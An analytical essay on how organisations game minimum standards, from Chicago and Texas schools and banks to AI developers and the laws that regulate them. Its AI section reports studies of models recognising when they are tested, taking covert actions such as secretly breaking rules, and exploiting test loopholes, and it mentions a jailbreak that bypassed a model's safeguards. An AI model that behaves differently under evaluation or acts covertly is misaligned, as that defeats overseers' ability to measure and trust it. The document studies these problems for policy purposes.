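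Economists have studied this problem since Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people rewarded for one measurable task take effort away from others. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, draws on that work to argue that whether a target does good depends on how organisations respond to it, and whether those responses also help the people the target is meant to serve. Coaching three pupils who just missed the pass mark helps at least those three, while exempting five pupils from the test helps only the school.

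### Pupils near the pass mark

Chicago's schools came under two schemes that judged them by how many pupils passed a test, a district one in 1996 and No Child Left Behind in 2002. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared pupils tested just after each scheme began with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest pupils. The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and the pattern of gains suggests that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near the current mark.

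These gains were real, so this is a milder problem than cheating. But the minimum standard did not help the pupils furthest below it, and the school's average would not show this. This outcome isn't inevitable, since pupils at every level of attainment gained in Kentucky's Focus Schools.

### Pupils who do not count

Florida introduced a new state test in 1996–97 and used it to identify weak schools, but did not count the scores of pupils with most kinds of disability. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) examined whether schools then began classifying more pupils as disabled. They followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties between 1991–92 and 1998–99.

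The timing provides the best evidence. Fourth grade was the first year in which the test counted, so a school that wanted to exempt a weak pupil had reason to do it between third and fourth grade. The table covers pupils not yet classified as disabled and shows the share whom schools moved into an exempt category by the following year. "Poor" means eligible for free school lunches.

| Grade the pupil was leaving | Poor, before the test | Poor, after | Others, before the test | Others, after |
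| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Second | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Third | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The share of children diagnosed with disabilities changed significantly only among poor third-graders, where it rose by half a percentage point. A general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities would probably have shown up in the other grades too.

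Figlio and Getzler's headline estimate is much larger. Comparing each pupil over time, they associate the test with a 5.6-percentage-point rise in the chance of being classified as disabled. When they control for the existing trend, the rise is about 1 point for better-off pupils and 5 for poor ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the raw counts, because the overall rate rose only 2 points (from 8.8% to 10.8%) between the last year before the test and 1998–99, and it had already been rising. The direction of the effect still seems secure. In the two counties with earlier test scores, schools reclassified low scorers disproportionately, and schools with many poor pupils did so more than others.

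*Tinkering toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) tested whether Texas schools exempted more pupils from testing when an exemption was more likely to change the school's rating. It compared exemption rates between groups of pupils in the same school and between schools, and found a moderate amount of strategic behaviour.

Closing one loophole may create another. No Child Left Behind required states to count disabled pupils and to set a separate target for them as a group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then have a reason to put able children with mild dyslexia into that group to raise its average. A more direct remedy is to make reclassification expensive for schools. Florida later offered vouchers to every pupil in special education, so a school that reclassified a child risked losing both the child and the funding.

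### Changed answers

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who altered their pupils' answer sheets. They had every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, and searched for classrooms with two unusual features:

1. Scores jumped in one year and then rose very little, or fell, in the next. Pupils usually keep part of what they have learned, but they don't keep answers that somebody else filled in.
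2. The answers themselves looked odd. Many pupils gave the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, for example, or got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either can happen by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms would show both if nobody cheated. In the simplest version of their method, the minimum number of cheating classrooms is

*N*(both) − *N* × *S* × *A*

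where *N* is the number of classrooms, *S* is the share with a score jump among classrooms whose answers look normal, and *A* is the share with odd answers among classrooms without a jump. Suppose there are 4,000 classrooms and both shares are 5%. Chance alone would produce 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 10 classrooms with both features. If 100 have both, at least 90 probably cheated. The simple version assumes that the two features are unrelated in honest classrooms, an assumption that Jacob and Levitt relax in their actual estimates.

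"Rotten Apples" (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) found serious cheating by teachers or administrators in at least 4–5% of Chicago classrooms a year, or about 200. Cheating became more common after 1996, when the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils who missed a minimum score. It rose in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils but not in those with average or better pupils, where the penalties were less likely to apply. Cheating was also rarer where it was harder, as in mixed-grade classrooms where pupils took two different tests at once.

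A minimum standard therefore puts the most pressure to cheat on the organisations it is meant to improve. Still, the great majority of classrooms showed no sign of altered answers, though the method would miss subtler cheating, such as giving students extra time.

### What happened to the pupils later

These studies show that schools game minimum standards, but they don't show whether pupils end up better or worse off overall. Deming and colleagues were able to examine this in Texas because state records there link pupils to their later college attendance and earnings.

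Texas rated its high schools by the share of tenth-graders who passed tests in reading, writing and mathematics. Each school's rating depended on the lowest pass rate in any subject among all large enough groups of pupils. To avoid the rating "Low Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000, so a school's risk of that rating could change from year to year. Deming and colleagues estimated the risk of a given rating for each year group that entered ninth grade between 1995 and 1999, and compared year groups within the same school. They assigned pupils to the first high school they attended, so a school could not improve its results in the study by removing pupils.

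Pupils in year groups at risk of the lowest rating scored higher in mathematics and took more mathematics courses, including advanced ones. They were more likely to finish high school on time and to graduate from a four-year college, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. Nearly all of these benefits went to pupils who had entered high school with low scores.

Pressure to win the higher rating of "Recognized", by contrast, did not improve test scores, and weak pupils took fewer mathematics courses, were less likely to go to college and earned less. According to Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, these schools seem to have responded mainly by exempting low scorers from the tests. Deming and colleagues call their evidence for this strong but suggestive.

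Simple arithmetic may explain part of the difference. Take two invented schools with 200 tenth-graders each, both four percentage points short of their target.

| | School avoiding the lowest rating | School seeking a higher rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target pass rate | 40% | 80% |
| Pupils who pass now | 72 (36%) | 152 (76%) |
| Extra pupils it must get through the test | 8 | 8 |
| Failing pupils it must exempt instead | 20 | 10 |

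If a school's target is a pass rate of *c*, exempting 1/*c* failing pupils helps it as much as bringing one up to the pass mark. That is 2.5 pupils at a target of 40% and 1.25 at 80%. Exempting pupils is therefore much less effective than teaching them when the target is low, but nearly as effective when it is high. The lower target would also take twice as many exemptions for the same benefit, and twenty new disability classifications in one year group would be harder to explain than ten.

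The consequences also differed. A Low Performing school had to undergo an evaluation that could end in layoffs or closure, whereas a school that missed the higher rating lost an honour. The mathematics test was only at roughly eighth-grade level, but pupils had to pass it to graduate, so teaching weak pupils enough to pass probably did them lasting good.

This is the best evidence in the literature that a floor can produce real improvement despite gaming, since the later earnings include the effects of any gaming. It doesn't show that the Texas system was good overall, because the study compares year groups under more and less pressure within that system and so leaves out anything the system did to all of them. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, give a much more negative account of the state's urban schools. They found that elementary schools disproportionately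 excluded low achievers from the state test, that gains on that test did not appear on a test without stakes, and that growing numbers of high-school pupils repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school.

### Banks that measure their own risk

The state writes the test for schools, but large banks can get approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank short of capital therefore has a reason to report less risk.

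A bank may estimate the trading loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The larger the estimate, the more capital the bank must hold. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, compared these estimates with the losses that followed. When a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its estimates significantly more often in the next quarter. A sudden rise in market volatility can also push losses above an estimate made in good faith, but that should happen at well-capitalised banks too. Banks understated their risk most often when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

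In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found the same problem in ordinary lending. German banks moved their loans onto their own models in stages after new rules took effect in 2007, which let the researchers compare loans under the two systems. Loans under the banks' own models had lower reported risk but defaulted more often. In an early version of the study, the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk.

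A bank that understates its risk does more harm than a school that prepares pupils for a test, because the bank then holds less capital to protect depositors. It also gives the regulator less reason to trust the figures it would use to judge whether the minimum standard is working.

### Restaurant grades and food poisoning

A regulator can check whether a score means anything by comparing it with an outcome that nobody is trying to manipulate. Restaurants seemed for years to provide a good example. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade, usually A, B or C, at the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Scores can rise because restaurants tidy up for an inspector or because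 inspectors are generous to restaurants just short of an A, but neither would reduce hospital admissions.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with illnesses that doctors must report by law, and did not reproduce the original result. The largest *Salmonella* outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Applying the original method to other Southern California counties also produced the same "effect", although none of them had changed how they graded restaurants.

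The re-analysis is more convincing, because a policy in Los Angeles cannot explain an equal fall in counties that did not have it. The grades may still have prevented milder illnesses that never reached a hospital or a public record, but the higher inspection scores no longer have a proven health benefit. An independent measure is only useful with a good comparison group, and even a widely cited result can turn out to be regression to the mean.

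### Safety tests of AI models

A minimum safety standard for AI developers could require tests of whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, for example, or avoids deceiving its users. But the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

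Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, even if nobody at the developer intended this.

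The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts, says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The tests may also be poor. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare results. Without such methods, a regulator can't tell whether a model that scores 91 against a floor of 90 passed by chance. Test questions and answers can also leak into models' training data. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) asked models to name the faulty file in a software project from only a description of the bug. They were right up to 76% of the time on a well-known public test, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside it, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.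 Most of this evidence concerns tests of ability, but a safety test with public questions could leak in the same way.

Developers also often choose which tests to run and which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level.

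Tests for dangerous abilities create the opposite temptation, because a low score is a pass. Unlike a school that prepares badly for a test, a developer that tests carelessly, with few attempts or poor tools, can pass because of it. A weak developer with few safety staff could therefore report the lowest scores in the industry without intending to deceive anyone. A minimum standard based on test results would need rules for how thorough the testing must be, as well as a pass mark.

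### Which safeguards help

Chicago tested several safeguards together. In spring 2002, Jacob and Levitt helped the school district choose about 120 classrooms to retest three to four weeks after the main test (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Trained staff from the district's accountability office gave a different version of the test and closely guarded the answer sheets. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms suspected of cheating, but held up in classrooms with large gains and normal answers, and in classrooms chosen at random. The retest therefore cleared good teachers as well as exposing bad ones, which matters if a regulator wants honest organisations to support the scheme.

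Unannounced tests work because an organisation that doesn't know when or how it will be tested has to perform well all the time. For AI, the model must also not know that it is being tested. A regulator could keep its questions secret, replace them often, and draw them from records of real use so that they look like ordinary requests. It could also examine samples of the model's actual work after release. A capable model might still recognise a test, and Schoen and colleagues' results suggest that testers should at least report how often the model seemed to do so.

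The best way to find out whether improvement is real is to check a second measure that carries no stakes. The gains that followed an F grade in Florida also appeared on a test of this kind, but the gains in urban Texas did not. For the banks, trading losses and interest rates served as the second measure. Such a measure stays reliable only while nobody is punished for a bad result, so a regulator should use a bad result as a reason to investigate rather than set a second pass mark. For AI developers, reported accidents and misuse could serve as the second measure, although serious cases are rare and developers may not report them all.

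Outside testers remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the accuracy of their reports still depends a good deal on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

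This safeguard has the strongest evidence of any that better measurement changed what organisations did. It also depended on the factories expecting the regulator to act on the results. By contrast, Chicago retested around 100 classrooms a year before 2002, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which the district disciplined anyone.

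## What minimum standards do AI developers face?

Accurate measurement improves weak organisations only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and few of the rules for AI developers require this. The rules are mainly process standards that require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None sets a maximum level of risk for a model the way banking law sets a minimum capital ratio.

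| Law and start date | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Emergency services office; Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
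| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | New office in the financial regulator; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditor; emergency agency; Attorney General | As in New York |
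| EU AI Act (duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and copyright policy for all; risk assessment, mitigation, security and incident reports for the most advanced | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The operations in the table are the calculations a computer performs while training a model. Lawmakers use the number of operations as a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

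### One template in three states

The three state laws share a core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's law, the first of the three, requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model and to report critical safety incidents (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

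The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and every three months it normally sends the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

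These duties cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Ten separate accidents that each seriously injured 20 people would not meet this definition.

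The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as an unauthorised access only if it leads to death or injury. Incident reports stay confidential in all three states, and the yearly public summaries won't identify developers, although the threat of publishing names had one of the largest effects on chicken plants.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the work to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Developers pay for the office, which can add reporting requirements. A large developer cannot develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement only has to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Act gives the office no power to reject a statement because the developer's safety work is poor,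 so the filing requirement does not work as a safety licence. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Illinois added an audit requirement that the other two states lack (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York had considered one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law left out both third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

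All three laws apply their main fines only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has to report a critical incident, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

### Who writes the standard?

The state laws largely let a developer write the standard it must meet. The laws list the topics a framework must cover, but the developer decides which test results would count as dangerous and how strong its safeguards should be. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

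The law fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less, and a weak developer can comply with a weak framework. Suppose two developers have equally risky models. One promises not to release any model that tests show gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while the other promises to "consider" the test results before deciding. If both models fail the test and both companies release them anyway, only the first faces a fine for breaking its framework. Hazard plans in meat plants have the same problem.

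Developers have less discretion under other parts of the laws. They can't choose the deadlines for incident reports or what a report on a new model must contain. They also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Customers, journalists and employees can compare a developer's conduct with the promises in its published framework. California also protects employees working on these risks if they report a violation.

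California's legislature anticipated some objections to SB 53 in the law's opening findings. It acknowledged that developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. It aimed to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, while accepting that their models may need a law later. It also conceded the main objection, that publishing a plan doesn't make a model safe. It described the law's purpose as transparency and said that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

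California and New York considered something closer to a performance standard. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the most expensive models. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025, but the final text omitted it. "Unreasonable risk" is much vaguer than a capital ratio, and a court would have had to decide what it meant, but the standard would have applied to the model itself, regardless of what the developer had promised.

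### What happens to a developer that falls short

A large developer that violates California's SB 53 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not require the developer to produce a plan for fixing the problem, whereas an undercapitalised bank must file a capital restoration plan. SB 53 also contains no power to stop a release, though it leaves other laws in place, and a prosecutor might find such a power there.

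A large enough fine can serve as a remedy, but these fines are small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Suppose it would gain $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if certain. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded about one in 12.

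New York's penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Each violation can bring a separate fine, and a public lawsuit could drive away a developer's customers, so the maximum fine understates the total deterrent. Still, the worst chicken plants seem to have found it cheaper to fail when failing carried no formal penalty, and a weak developer may have fewer customers who care about safety.

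Illinois comes closest to requiring remediation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor will examine each large developer every year from 2028. The auditor will describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. The developer has no explicit duty to follow the recommendations, but a continuing failure to comply would presumably appear in the next report and could bring a fine of up to $3 million.

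The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a weak framework. The Act bars financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act requires none of the safeguards that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

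### Europe's wider powers

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It covers anyone who places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges, as European Commission guidance explains. All of these providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. (Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt from some of this.)

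Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, normally have further duties. They must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

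The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework, defines levels of risk and decides which ones are acceptable. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. Signing reduces the developer's administrative burden and gives it more legal certainty.

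The developer again writes much of its own standard. But the underlying legal duty is to assess and mitigate the risks, so a developer can't discharge it merely by keeping a weak promise. The Commission can also test a model itself and disagree with the developer's conclusion. Enforcement can proceed as follows:

1. The AI Office holds a "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider, an informal discussion of its safety work.
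2. If that is not enough, the Commission can demand information and documents.
3. It can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts.
4. It can then require the provider to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
5. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

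The European Commission's *Article 93*, a page of its guide to the Act, describes the fourth step. The Commission may "request" these measures, and a provider that refuses can be fined. A provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This is the closest equivalent in AI law to a bank's capital restoration plan, but no fixed threshold triggers it and the Commission has no deadline to act.

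The rules for evaluating models are unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should help keep test questions secret. The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

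It is less clear whether the Commission will use these powers. It could use them from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August". The Commission took its first formal step later that month, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

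An information request identifies problems but doesn't require anyone to fix them. The preference for dialogue is reasonable at first, because both sides are still learning what good practice looks like. It also resembles the informal approach of American bank supervisors before 1991, which often failed to fix weak banks.

### A model taken offline without a published standard

The strongest intervention against a developer so far relied on none of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, and on Claude Fable 5, a public version with additional safeguards that Anthropic had just launched. The grounds were national security, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026).

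The government said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Mythos worried security experts because it was skilled at exploiting software weaknesses. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar ones.

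The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. In late June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side described the technical changes that led to the approval. Zafar (2026) goes further in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writing that the department never explained the controls. That seems too strong, since the government did cite a jailbreak. But it never published how resistant to jailbreaks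 a model has to be, or how it would test this.

The suspension shows that a government can make a developer act within days if it can cut off the developer's customers. But it had serious faults as a minimum standard. Other developers could not check whether their own models would pass. If Anthropic was right that rival models had similar weaknesses, the government acted against only one of the companies with the problem. Anthropic also had the highest grade in the July assessment of developers' safety practices. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Fable 5 became safer, because the changes are secret.

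There is a case for acting this way in an emergency. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw may not have time to write a general rule, and publishing the details could help attackers. That justifies keeping the particular jailbreak secret, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish a general test or a procedure for appeals.

### Proposals for a federal standard

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. It provides for evaluators, and a court could order a model blocked only at a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The suspension of Fable 5 shows why a developer might want a judge involved, since a court would normally require evidence and give reasons.

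The objection is that the threshold for blocking a model is very high. State laws use almost the same figures to define the risks that a developer must plan for. Under this threshold, the government could not block a model merely because its developer had skipped tests or had poor safeguards. American bank supervisors, by contrast, can restrict a bank while it still has capital left. A defender could answer that blocking a product used by millions is drastic, and that less serious failings should bring lighter penalties. That is reasonable, but it makes the lighter penalties more important.

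In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, compared with a total of $1 million for a first violation in the states. The bill would make participation compulsory but doesn't set a score that a model must reach. Blumenthal defended it by saying that AI companies had rushed products to market without basic testing.

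ARI's proposal would hold each covered developer's self-written framework to minimum federal requirements. Regulators could, for example, specify which dangerous abilities every developer must test for and how thoroughly. This would still be a process standard, but a weak developer could no longer satisfy it with a vague promise.

The strictest option is government approval before release, as with new medicines. A developer would have to show that its model met a government standard before selling it, so a weak developer could not release a substandard model and fix it later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023.

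OpenAI has since objected to one version of this, a June 2026 White House request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It complied, but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Critics of the Fable 5 suspension also argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. A more basic difficulty is that regulators need reliable tests to approve models, and models can already recognise many of the existing ones. An unreliable test would delay safe models and let dangerous ones through. Leland's warning about industries that set their own standards would also apply if the leading developers helped to write this standard.

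Supporters of approval can reply that published criteria and deadlines would remove much of the arbitrariness seen in June. They can add that governments already decide informally who may use a new model, so developers have to choose between an informal process and a formal one. These are good reasons to write the rules down, but doing so wouldn't improve the tests.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable and does not cover companies that did not sign, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which both received failing marks in July.

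Even so, the accord could gain some legal force through the state laws. If a large developer writes the accord's promises into its safety framework, breaking them would violate SB 53. Falsely claiming to manage catastrophic risks as the accord requires might also count as a misleading statement. A developer can avoid this by leaving the promises out of its framework and saying little about them.

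### How much of a complete scheme exists

The table shows how far the existing laws and the Fable 5 suspension supply each of the five steps of a complete scheme.

| | Measure | Cut-off | Identification | Remediation | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Developer's own tests and reports | Mostly the developer's own framework | Attorney General, helped by reports and whistleblowers | None specified | Small fine |
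| New York | As in California | As in California | New state office and Attorney General | None specified | Small fine |
| Illinois | As in California, plus a yearly audit | As in California | Auditor's published report | Recommendations, with no duty to follow them | Small fine |
| EU | Developer's tests, which the Commission can check with its own | A duty to reduce systemic risks, with no numerical limit | AI Office | Commission can require specific measures | Large fine, restriction or withdrawal |
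| Fable 5 suspension | A partner's jailbreak | Unpublished | Commerce Department | Changes agreed in private | Loss of access for all customers |

The proposals would fill different gaps. Anthropic's draft would add evaluators at the measuring stage and a court-ordered block as a sanction. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the government measure models. ARI's minimum requirements would replace part of the cut-off that developers now set for themselves. Requiring approval before release would combine a cut-off with the strongest sanction, a ban on selling models that fail. The accord mostly concerns measurement by its auditors.

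Only the EU has a published scheme with all five steps, and its cut-off depends heavily on the Commission's judgement. In the American states, the largest gap is remediation. Illinois could fill much of that gap without a new test. It could require developers to correct each material failing before the next audit, and fine them more if an auditor finds the same failing again.

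## Have the weakest AI developers improved?

California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU could not enforce its own until August, so neither has had long to change how developers behave. The best record of what has happened so far is the July *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI. The index gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

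### Who rose and who fell

Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including testing for dangerous abilities, the content of safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. They used 37 indicators, which they could weigh as they saw fit, and evidence the institute had gathered by 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a D− 0.7 and an F 0.

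The table's last column shows which parts of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice each company had signed by September 2026, according to the European Commission's list.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Published a safety framework? | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes | All |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | All |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | All |
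| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes | None |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D− | D | No | None |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D− | D− | No | None |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes | Safety chapter |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D | No | None |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not included | No | All |

Of the eight companies that were also in the previous edition, from winter 2025, only Meta improved. It had published a more detailed framework, run more tests and offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws related to catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noticed that it took severe risks more seriously after a change of leadership.

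xAI went the other way. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure linking test results to decisions about releasing a model. Reviewers also criticised the reported use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. DeepSeek and Mistral gave the reviewers little to assess.

Of the five companies that had a D or D−, one rose, one stayed the same and three fell, even though regression to the mean would normally lift the weakest performers a little when they are measured again. That makes it hard to argue that the weakest developers have improved, but the index is weaker evidence that they got worse.

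xAI's score fell partly because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the area called "current harms". These probably don't explain the whole fall. xAI's earlier D was worth at least 1.0, so it lost at least 0.35 points overall. Each area counts for a sixth of the total, so for current harms alone to explain the fall, xAI's grade in that area would have had to drop by at least 2.1 points, more than the distance from a C to an F.

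Failing to reply to the institute's survey may matter more. Every company received it, and the four that did not reply had the lowest scores. One of them, xAI, had replied to every earlier edition. Not replying lowers a company's score directly, because one indicator records whether it took part, and indirectly, because reviewers then have less information. The institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The index is therefore stronger evidence that the lowest-rated companies disclose little than that their safety practices are poor.

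The grades also depend on what the reviewers and the institute value. Another indicator credits companies that endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company might reasonably decline to sign. The reviewers may also expect more as models become more capable, which would lower the grade of a company that changed nothing.

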